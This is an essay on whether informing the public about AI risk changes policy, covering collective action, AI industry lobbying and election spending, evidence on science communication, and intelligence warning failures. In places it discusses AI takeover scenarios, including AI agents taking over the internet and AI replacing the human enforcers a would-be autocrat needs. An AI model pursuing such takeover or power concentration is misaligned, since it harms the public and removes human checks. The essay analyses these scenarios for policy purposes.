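The same events also support a more hopeful reading. In under eight months, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to demanding one, and both of his reasons were things he had recently learned. Musk had pointedly stayed out of the industry's other calls for a slowdown that year, but backed this one within an hour. Someone who thinks ignorance is the main danger could say that the warnings of 2023 prepared people to recognise the evidence when it came, and that this better knowledge changed what they did.

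The lack of legislation after eleven weeks is weak evidence against this reading. The European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. But he estimates in his September essay that AI agents could become capable of taking over the entire internet between March and September 2027. If he is right, and governments take three years to turn what they know about the risk into law, the law will come too late.

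The people with the most power to make a slowdown binding also don't share the alarmed leaders' view of the danger. Sacks objected in October that a safety bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). When Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some training, as he had dared them to, he still called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Finnveden's optimism was about a government that saw a significant chance of takeover, and the American government has not acted as if it sees one. Its conduct in 2026 is therefore little evidence of how a government that took the danger seriously would act.

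## Can powerful interests prevail over a well-informed majority?

More than 75% of Americans expressed fears or concerns about the growth of AI in a September CNN poll cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Yet the US government has set no binding limit on how fast companies may develop AI. This may be because the people who profit from AI are better organised than the people who bear its risks. If so, informing the public further might change little.

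Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the villages downstream get the pollution. The risk from AI is mostly an externality too. A company head who took a 1% chance of killing everyone would be risking their own life, but also the lives of some eight billion other people who had no say and would see little of the profit.

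### Why ten firms can beat 100 million citizens

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake. Everyone in the large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others.

Suppose ten firms would each gain $1 billion by blocking a rule, and 100 million citizens would each lose $500. The citizens would lose $50 billion in total, five times the firms' total gain. Suppose also that either side can shift the chance that the rule is blocked by one percentage point for every $5 million it spends.

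One percentage point is worth $10 million to each of the ten firms, so any of them would pay the $5 million alone. They can also easily share the bill, because each would notice if another didn't pay. The same percentage point is worth $500 million to the citizens together and would cost them five cents each. But one citizen's five cents changes the odds by only one part in ten billion, which is worth about five millionths of a cent to that citizen. So a citizen who cares only about money keeps the five cents whatever the others do, even if every citizen knows all these figures.

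Higher stakes don't remove the problem. If the rule would lower everyone's chance of dying by one percentage point, and each person valued that at $100,000, a five-cent contribution would still be worth only a thousandth of a cent to the person who made it.

The same reasoning applies to learning. Studying a bill can take a voter an evening, and one vote hardly ever decides the result. Some public ignorance therefore results from weak incentives, and tools that made learning easier would reduce it.

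Olson's argument describes a tendency with known exceptions. A large group can organise if it offers members something outsiders don't get, such as the legal help a trade union provides. Many people also vote and give to charity at a net loss to themselves, because they care about more than their own gain. An ambitious politician can also build a career by taking up a grievance that millions of people share.

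### Does American policy follow the majority?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. When four in five rich Americans supported a change, the government adopted it about 45% of the time, compared with 18% when only one in five supported it. Once their model accounted for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups, the chance of adoption stayed at around 30% no matter how many people on average incomes were in favour.

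Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they often wanted the same things as the rich. Gilens (2015) argues in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that this is not enough, because people who get what they want only when the powerful happen to agree with them have no influence of their own.

Critics drew a different conclusion from the same data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that the rich and the middle class agreed more than 90% of the time, and that the rich won only a little more often when they disagreed. With so few disagreements, it is hard to estimate statistically whose support mattered. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used a simulation to argue that Gilens and Page's model could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens, which Gilens and Page disputed. Enns's *Relative Policy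 Support and Coincidental Representation* showed that the two groups tended to rank policies in much the same order, even when their levels of support differed. Policy therefore ended up about where it would have been if politicians had listened only to the middle class.

Gilens replied that where the preferences of the affluent and the middle class diverged, the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. But that comparison covered only about 5% of the data. If the middle class had done equally well in those cases, about 20 decisions in more than two decades would have gone differently.

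The dispute was still going in 2026. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns concluded that the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!" His interviewer in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026) suggested that people had always understood such headlines as relative claims.

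The critics make a good case that average citizens have some influence. But even on their reading, a majority that disagrees with the rich wins only about half the time. The surveys also recorded what people wanted but not how much they knew, so the study can't show whether better-informed majorities win more often.

Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. This finding doesn't depend on the disputed model, and it may matter more for AI, because new limits on AI would be a change and American government makes it hard to change anything.

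### What the AI industry spent, and what it got

The AI industry's lobbying has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI that year, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million and that Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 spending.

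Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company.

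The election money was larger, and much of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

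The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes it as working to head off stricter regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and so did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together with his wife, Anna. Brockman later signed OpenAI's call for shared limits on superintelligence. He could consistently want light rules for today's AI and strict ones for superintelligence, but so far he has funded only the push for light rules. Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

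Sataua's figures for some of the closest or most expensive races show how little the money bought:

| Race | Spending by the AI networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost by about 4 points |
| Florida 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, $857,000 for his opponent | Moskowitz won |
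| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |

Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. His defeat was therefore not a clear victory for the industry. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected datacentres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

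Win rates can hide such failures, because a super PAC can back candidates who would have won anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats may still help the network by rewarding friendly politicians. White argues that much of its leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of it. A run of expensive defeats reduces that fear.

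The AI networks seem to have noticed that their support had become a liability. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The industry has also failed to get the law it most wanted, a single national framework in place of different rules in every state (The Next Web, 2026). The Senate removed a measure of that kind from a bill in 2025. President Trump then warned states not to regulate AI, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that six months later they were increasingly doing so. Two drafts in Congress would have overridden state laws. The House draft would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft would also have let the federal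 government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither was law by early December.

All this is evidence that money doesn't simply buy policy, but the evidence is limited. The $79 million was about a thousandth of what Anthropic alone raised on the stock market in November, so the industry could spend far more. The two networks also partly cancelled each other out because Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future want different things, whereas the ten firms in the example above all want the same thing.

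The voters' hostility may also have had little to do with catastrophe. People near a proposed datacentre worry about electricity bills, water and noise. They are a fairly small group with a lot at stake, the kind Olson expected to organise well. Their success doesn't show that 100 million people could organise against a risk they all share.

### When people want different things

Firms that block a useful rule have a conflict of interest with everyone else. In the example above, the citizens could in principle pay each firm $1.1 billion to accept the rule and still be $39 billion better off. A conflict of values is different, because people could agree on every fact, have nothing to gain financially, and still disagree about what is worth risking.

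Some people would accept a considerable risk of catastrophe for the chance of a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing. He deliberately considers only people who already exist. If someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,000 if it goes well, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of doom is below 96%. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept the same figures and find even a 1% risk outrageous.

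Others want progress for its own sake. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a founding text of the effective accelerationism movement, declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". People who hold this view wouldn't necessarily see AI replacing humans as a disaster, so proving to them that it is likely might not change their minds.

National advantage is a third motive. Leopold Aschenbrenner called a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) "The Free World Must Prevail". He takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and wants the United States to stay ahead partly to have time to deal with it. But a reader who cares more about avoiding extinction than about which country leads could accept his account of the facts and still prefer a joint halt.

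In practice, values, interests and beliefs are hard to separate. Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He also invests in AI companies and doubts that AI threatens humanity. If new evidence convinced him of the danger, he might change his position or keep it for his other reasons.

Facts can matter even when values are fixed. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the chance of doom from 20% to 10%, and people want only to live long enough to benefit from superintelligence. A 40-year-old will almost certainly survive the delay, so waiting raises the chance of benefiting from 80% to nearly 90%. An 85-year-old man has about a 20% chance of dying in those two years, so waiting lowers his chance of benefiting from 80% to about 72%. Telling both of them about the benefits of a delay would persuade the 40-year-old to wait but give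 the 85-year-old a reason to hurry.

### How interests produce ignorance

Powerful interests sometimes create ignorance, so those who see ignorance as the main danger and those who see powerful interests as the main danger can both be right. In 1954, American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by running an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the research and promised to fund more of it. One tobacco company stated the strategy, "Doubt is our product," in an internal memo from 1969.

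Fossil fuel companies did something similar. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that 63% to 83% of the projections ExxonMobil's scientists reported from 1977 to 2003 had proved accurate. Meanwhile, the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science. A 1998 plan drafted for the American Petroleum Institute defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

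These campaigns suggest that better public knowledge would make some difference. The companies knew their business well, and they would hardly have spent decades paying to create doubt if they had expected an informed public to do nothing. But the campaigns also show that giving people the facts may not be enough when somebody with more money is trying to confuse them.

The AI industry has not yet behaved in quite this way. Several of its leaders have warned the public about extinction, whereas no tobacco executive warned the public about cancer in the 1950s. The Campaign Legal Center compares AI companies to the oil and drug industries because of their political spending, but does not accuse them of a similar campaign against scientific findings. A more common tactic is to campaign on other issues. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs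 funded mostly by Meta and Google put more than $20 million into state races, and that most of their advertisements didn't discuss AI. Those advertisements didn't give voters false information about AI, but they also didn't explain why an AI company was paying for them.

### Would informed people refuse to help seize power?

Some people who work on AI risk argue that knowledge is a defence against the powerful. They worry that a president, a general or a company might use AI to take control of a country. Most attempts to seize power need a lot of help, and people who understand their own interests are harder to recruit. An aspiring autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a majority in parliament if voters and legislators could see that they would be worse off as a result.

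History gives this argument some support. Control of information has often played a part in democratic decay, and some researchers find that freedom of expression is usually among the first freedoms to go, though others find a different order. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that military coups are basically coordination games. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters often seize the broadcasting station because the coup will probably succeed if they can make everyone believe it already has. Reliable public information would make this deception harder.

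Even on this view, knowledge cannot always prevent a power grab. Some people may really gain from one, and understanding their interests would make them more willing to join it. An executive who is already strong enough can act before the public finds out, or make a deal with powerful companies at the public's expense. Defenders of the argument reply that an informed public should have seen this coming and organised to prevent it. But the 100 million citizens who each stood to lose $500 could also see what was coming, and each still had a reason to leave the organising to someone else.

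AI may weaken this defence further. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, fewer people would be in a position to refuse, and what the rest of the public understood would matter less.

### What decides which side wins

Much depends on which side needs a new law. A federal law normally has to pass both houses of Congress and get the president's signature, so a determined minority can often stop one. The industry failed to get the law it needed to override the states, and supporters of a speed limit on AI have also failed to get one passed. Inaction hurts those supporters more, because companies can keep building more capable AI while Congress does nothing.

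How much the public has to do also matters. Voters could reject a datacentre by marking a ballot once, and could see what they were voting on. A law to slow AI research would need sustained pressure on Congress and then close attention to its wording. Few voters could tell whether a rule on using one model to help build the next was strict or easy to evade. The companies' lobbyists could, and they would still be working on it after most of the public had stopped paying attention.

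## Does telling people about a risk change what they do?

Many campaigns about AI risk assume that people fail to act mainly because they lack facts about the danger. Researchers call this assumption the information deficit model. If it were right, explaining the danger clearly would do much to make a society safe.

The model came out of research on public attitudes to science. In the 1980s, scientists and governments in North America and Europe worried that the public was becoming more sceptical of science and might stop funding it. Surveys then found that most people knew little textbook science. Many researchers concluded that ignorance caused the scepticism, and that people would accept nuclear power or genetic engineering once they understood it. Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* describes the resulting approach as one-way communication, where scientists supply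 knowledge and the public accepts it more or less uncritically.

Researchers turned against the model partly because surveys kept finding only a weak link between what people know about science and what they think of it. Critics also argued that people often object to a technology because they distrust the companies and regulators behind it, or because it conflicts with their values. Toomey and Elliott still argue that more evidence doesn't help where scepticism comes from values (*Does science communication have its goals wrong?*, 2026).

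The model treats three steps as one. Knowledge has to change a person's attitude, the attitude has to lead to an intention, and the person has to act on the intention. A smoker may learn that smoking causes cancer but not worry much about it, worry but not decide to quit, or decide to quit but smoke again the next morning. A study of what smokers know about cancer therefore can't show whether any of them quit.

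### Do people who know more science think differently about it?

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. Interviewers asked people whether statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves" were true or false, and what they thought of science and particular technologies.

Allum and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.08 between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it, after allowing for age, sex and education. The coefficient is in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. On this estimate, someone whose quiz score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people's, would have a more favourable attitude to science than only about 53% of people.

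The link was stronger, at 0.14, between general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole. It disappeared for genetically modified food and was slightly negative for environmental science. But people who knew more about biology and genetics tended to view genetically modified food more favourably, which suggests that relevant knowledge matters more than general knowledge. The link is weak but seems to be real. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries.

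These surveys can't show whether learning science makes people like it, since people who like science may learn more of it. They also measured approval of science and technology, whereas people who warn about AI want the public to be more afraid of it. General science lessons might even work slightly against those warnings, since the first people who wanted to educate the public hoped to reduce fear of new technology.

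### Does better reasoning only deepen disagreement?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on science and arithmetic and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 (Kahan, Peters et al., 2012, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*). People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, though they should have been more worried if ignorance explained public indifference. In figures from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, less worried people answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly on average, and more worried people 12.3.

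The average hid opposite trends in two groups. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, concern rose slightly with knowledge and numeracy (a correlation of 0.08). Among people who favoured hierarchy and disliked collective interference, it fell slightly (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among their most knowledgeable and numerate members. But values mattered far more than test scores. The first group rated the risk at 7.4 on average and the second at about 3.2.

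Kahan's explanation resembles Olson's account of why citizens don't organise. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over it. Colleagues may avoid an Oklahoma oil refinery worker who sounds anxious about warming, or a Boston professor who calls it a hoax. Both have good reason to believe what the people around them believe, and Kahan suggests that people who reason well are better at explaining away evidence against their beliefs.

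That last suggestion has not held up well. Its best-known support was a later experiment in which Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of results about gun control. Numerate people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five divisive topics. People did show political bias, as they were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side, but numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. Of the earlier independent attempts that Stagnaro and colleagues cite, one reproduced Kahan's result, six failed to and three had mixed results. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that more numerate people were less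 biased on one measure, but its result on another was inconclusive.

The pattern in the 2012 survey still holds, but it could have a simpler cause, such as knowledgeable people having heard more of their own side's arguments. This evidence removes most of the reason to fear that teaching people to reason better would backfire. Political identity will probably still affect how people read evidence about AI, especially if one party takes up AI safety and the other opposes it.

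### How far along the chain do messages get?

A message about one particular danger is very different from a general science education, and an experiment can test its effects. Three large projects measured several outcomes, so they show roughly which ones such messages affect and which they don't.

- van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments that told people about scientific agreement on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines.
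- *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to respond to climate change, on 59,440 participants in 63 countries.
- Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023), in *Digital public health interventions at scale*, analysed 819 randomised experiments in which 174 organisations promoted COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook and Instagram.

| Research | Largest effect | Smaller effects, or none |
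|---|---|---|
| 43 experiments on scientific agreement | Belief that scientists agree: 0.55 standard deviations | Belief in the facts themselves: 0.12 standard deviations |
| Climate trial in 63 countries | Willingness to share information: 12.1% with the best method | Belief: 2.3%; support for policies: 2.6%; effortful tree-planting task: no increase |
| 819 vaccine experiments | Feeling informed about how to get vaccinated: 1.2 percentage points | Willingness to get vaccinated: no significant change |

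The messages mainly affected the things they were best suited to change. People told that scientists agree came to believe that scientists agree, and the average person who heard this was more convinced of it than about 71% of those who hadn't. The average person who heard the message was more convinced of the scientific facts themselves than only about 55% of those who hadn't. In the climate trial, sharing information was easy and many people were willing to do it. Getting trees planted took effort, and several of the methods reduced the number planted.

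Changing what people believe does not guarantee a change in the attitudes that go with those beliefs. In surveys, people who think doctors and scientists agree about vaccines are more likely to support vaccination. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) reports experiments in which messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points, but it found no causal evidence that the messages increased support.

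Studies of actual behaviour have found similar results. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist and colleagues, 2023) combined ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies of attempts to change behaviour outside the laboratory. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish successes, the average effect was about 7 percentage points. In trials with more than 9,000 participants, it was about 2 percentage points. These large trials often reached people who had not volunteered, as a public campaign must. Payments and comparisons with other people worked best, while education and feedback on people's own behaviour worked least well.

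The effects may also fade. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) pooled trials with about three million observations and found a very small effect, about 0.09 standard deviations, with no evidence that it lasted once the intervention stopped. *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change* (van der Linden and Goldberg, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found an average effect at least twice as large. Doubling the first estimate gives about 0.18, which is still small and close to the corrected estimate from the 430 studies.

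### When is a small effect worth having?

On average, the vaccine advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points from 55.7%, or by five or six people in every thousand. A typical experiment could reliably detect only effects of about six points or more, so hardly any organisation could tell whether its campaign had worked. Only 99 of the 819 experiments passed a lenient test of statistical significance, and about 82 would have passed by chance even if no advertisement had worked.

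But the campaigns reached 2.1 billion people, so even a 0.55% effect, too small for any one health ministry to notice, changed the answers of about 11.6 million people. The campaigns cost $39.4 million in all, or about $3.41 for each person whose answer changed.

People can change their survey answers without getting vaccinated. Athey and colleagues estimated that each additional vaccination cost $5.68, but they inferred this from how survey answers and vaccination rates vary together across American counties. They couldn't observe whether people who saw an advertisement went to a clinic. If the effect faded quickly, or the people it reached faced other obstacles, the true cost would be higher.

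Trials that measured behaviour have had mixed results. In *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (2021), short videos by American doctors and nurses urged people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. In counties where more people were shown the videos, the distance people travelled before the holidays fell by about one percentage point more than elsewhere, but just as many people left home on the holidays themselves. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* (2023) found that UNICEF's advertisements had no effect on vaccination coverage in Ukraine.

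The value of a small effect also depends on how people's choices add up. Each extra vaccination protects somebody, even if nearly everyone else ignores the advertisement. But a law needs a majority, so the same effect may decide the vote or change nothing. Suppose five million people vote in a referendum on AI and the side that wants restrictions is losing by one point, or 50,000 votes. If a campaign persuaded 0.55% of all voters, or 27,500 people, to switch to that side, the margin would shift by 55,000 votes and the restrictions would pass. If that side were losing by ten points, the same campaign would not change the result.

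Most Americans already have concerns about AI, so American advocates would probably gain more from a message that gets some of those people to vote on the issue than from one that raises concern by another half a point.

### A defence of one-way communication

In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model*, published in July 2026, Besley and Yeo argued that critics of the model had drawn too broad a lesson. The evidence against it, they wrote, shows only that textbook knowledge is weakly related to favourable attitudes to science, not that giving people information is useless. They pointed to substantial evidence that well-designed messages can change beliefs and feelings, even when the audience can't reply. Such messages deal with the risks and benefits of a course of action, what other people do and approve of, what the audience is able to do, and whether the source deserves trust.

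They are right that the surveys are weak evidence about what a message on vaccine safety would do. The surveys found a weak link between people's attitudes and their knowledge of facts such as that electrons are smaller than atoms, but those facts don't help anyone judge whether a vaccine is safe. Recent trials also support their view that information can change beliefs. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (Wertz, Babińska and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 field studies in which factual Instagram advertisements made the beliefs of people who don't follow the news more accurate. The effects were limited in *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* (2026), where three of four campaigns raised the perceived importance of vaccination by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, but worries about side effects did not change significantly.

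The defence is more cautious about behaviour. Besley and Yeo write that changes in belief and feeling often go together with behaviour, which is weaker than saying they cause it. They also give up much of the original model, because facts about the danger are only one item on their list of useful content.

The hardest information to give people about AI risk is what they can do about it. A health service can tell people where to find a clinic. Athey and colleagues cite a Californian trial in which a text message, sent a day after people learned they were eligible for a vaccine, raised vaccination by 3.6 percentage points. Many of those people presumably wanted the vaccine already and needed only a prompt. Someone newly frightened of AI takeover can write to a legislator or sign a petition, but neither protects that person unless many others do the same and the government responds.

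### What happens when the message is about AI?

Research on messages about AI risk is recent, and much of it measures what people believe rather than what they do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

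The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, raising them by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. However, the respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and they answered just after hearing one of the researchers argue his case. The surveys had no question about what anyone intended to do. The share who agreed that reducing the extinction risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%.

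King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment with workers who had an algorithm as their boss. Expert commentary on AI's effects on society changed their views on whether governments should use AI to make decisions, and the change was still present days later. Good or bad treatment by the algorithm did not change those views. Sceptics became more supportive after reading about the benefits, while reading about risks such as racial bias could reduce support.

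The AI industry, like its critics, can use information to influence the public too. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI.

Warnings about extinction seem to be a poor way to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) found that, among 1,063 people, threats to jobs and children mobilised them most and existential risk least. In March 2026, a larger randomised trial by the British research group Social Change Lab had a similar result for extinction. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, 3,467 British adults in the trial read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction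 14. These look like relative scores, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is an easy behaviour, though, and we can't tell from this figure alone how many would have signed without reading anything. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away thoughts of their own death, and that a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue.

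Some campaigners therefore try to raise other harms before they mention catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members registered their reactions to messages about AI. A story that began with jobs, datacentres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with future catastrophe appealed to both conservatives and liberals. The groups were not a randomised trial, so they can't show that this order works better than another.

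Campaigns that start with familiar harms may leave larger dangers unaddressed. Someone angry about a datacentre's use of water may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere, and a law to protect children from chatbots would not necessarily slow the development of superintelligence. The founder argues that narrow campaigns can create testing and oversight that also help against larger dangers, but admits that this is the essay's least proven claim. Campaigners may not have to choose between the two, though. The founder cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

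### Would the same messages work on legislators and executives?

None of these experiments tested whether a message changes how a legislator votes or what the head of an AI company builds, so applying their results to people in power is a matter of judgement. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of officials in 2022 and 2023, but surveys of opinion can't show what a warning would make officials do.

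Kahan's explanation gives some reason to hope that information influences leaders more than ordinary citizens. Citizens lose little by being wrong about climate change or AI because their opinions have so little effect on what happens. A president's opinion could have a large effect, so a president has more reason to get it right. But powerful people can also lose more by disagreeing with their own side. A legislator may lose donors or the party's support, and an executive may lose their job. If Kahan is right about why people cling to their group's beliefs, information should influence leaders most before their party or company has committed to a position.

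Leaders also find it harder to turn an intention into a result, since a legislator needs a majority and an executive has to contend with rivals. Vaccination was an easier case, because people can usually get vaccinated and benefit whatever others choose. Even so, the advertisements did not detectably increase people's willingness to get vaccinated.

An effect of 0.55 percentage points changes what about 11 million people do in an audience of two billion, but less than one person in a senate of 100. To influence a legislature, campaigners therefore need a large effect on a few people, which they are more likely to get from repeated meetings than from advertisements.

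According to its founder's essay, the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, and did so by talking about catastrophic risk, the subject that moves the public least. Legislators may respond to it better because they know what they can do about it. But without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have given their support anyway. Public support is also much easier for a politician to give than a difficult vote, and the same essay describes Britain's AI bill as stalled.

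## Why do governments fail to act on warnings they have received?

Governments pay analysts, diplomats and spies to warn them of danger, so they don't have to rely on campaigners. But leaders have often failed to act on the warnings they received, a problem political scientists call the warning-response gap. The best-known cases come from wars and natural disasters, where historians can compare what leaders heard with what happened next.

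According to George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, three things affect whether leaders recognise a threat. The first is how clearly evidence of the danger (the signal) stands out from all the other reports reaching the government at the same time (the noise). The second is what leaders already expect, because people need much less evidence to believe something they expected than something they had ruled out. The third is what leaders would gain or lose by doing so. A leader who accepts a warning may have to spend money, break a promise or admit that a policy has failed, and so has a reason to find the evidence unconvincing. Better information can strengthen the signal, but it may do little to change leaders' expectations and nothing to reduce what they would lose by accepting a warning.

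Warnings are most useful when they come early, while leaders still have many options and some of them are easy. But early evidence is usually ambiguous, and leaders have understandable reasons to put off a hard choice: the danger may pass, better evidence may arrive, and other crises need decisions immediately. By the time the evidence is strong enough to settle the question, the easy options may be gone.

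### Korea in 1950

George and Holl use the North Korean invasion of South Korea on 25 June 1950 to illustrate the problem. The United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea in 1949. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described an American defence line in Asia that excluded Korea.

The CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* quotes a February 1949 report in which CIA analysts predicted that a US troop withdrawal would probably lead to an invasion eventually. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, describes the warnings that followed. In the spring of 1950, the CIA's monthly reports described a North Korean military build-up. On 10 May, South Korea's defence ministry told a press conference that North Korean troops were massing at the border. Reports in June described North Korea clearing civilians from the border area, reserving all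 transport for military use, and moving infantry and tanks forward. On 20 June, the CIA reported that North Korea could invade at any time, and President Truman and his secretaries of state and defence received copies. The invasion five days later still caught them by surprise.

Much of the failure to act came from what officials in Washington expected. They believed that North Korea did nothing without Soviet orders, that Moscow would order an invasion only as a prelude to world war, and that it wasn't ready for one. A CIA paper of 19 June set out most of this argument, and the State Department and military intelligence agreed with it. They were right that Moscow mattered, since the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, had discussed his plans with Stalin and won his approval. But they wrongly assumed that Stalin would approve an invasion only if he wanted a general war. They therefore took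 the tanks at the border as evidence that North Korea could invade, but not that it intended to.

Accepting the warning would also have forced a painful decision. George and Holl think the administration would have had to reconsider its policy of not committing itself to South Korea's defence. It would have had to choose between reversing that policy by sending troops and knowingly abandoning the country. Officials who thought an invasion unlikely didn't have to make that choice. On 30 June, five days after the attack, Truman authorised the use of American ground troops.

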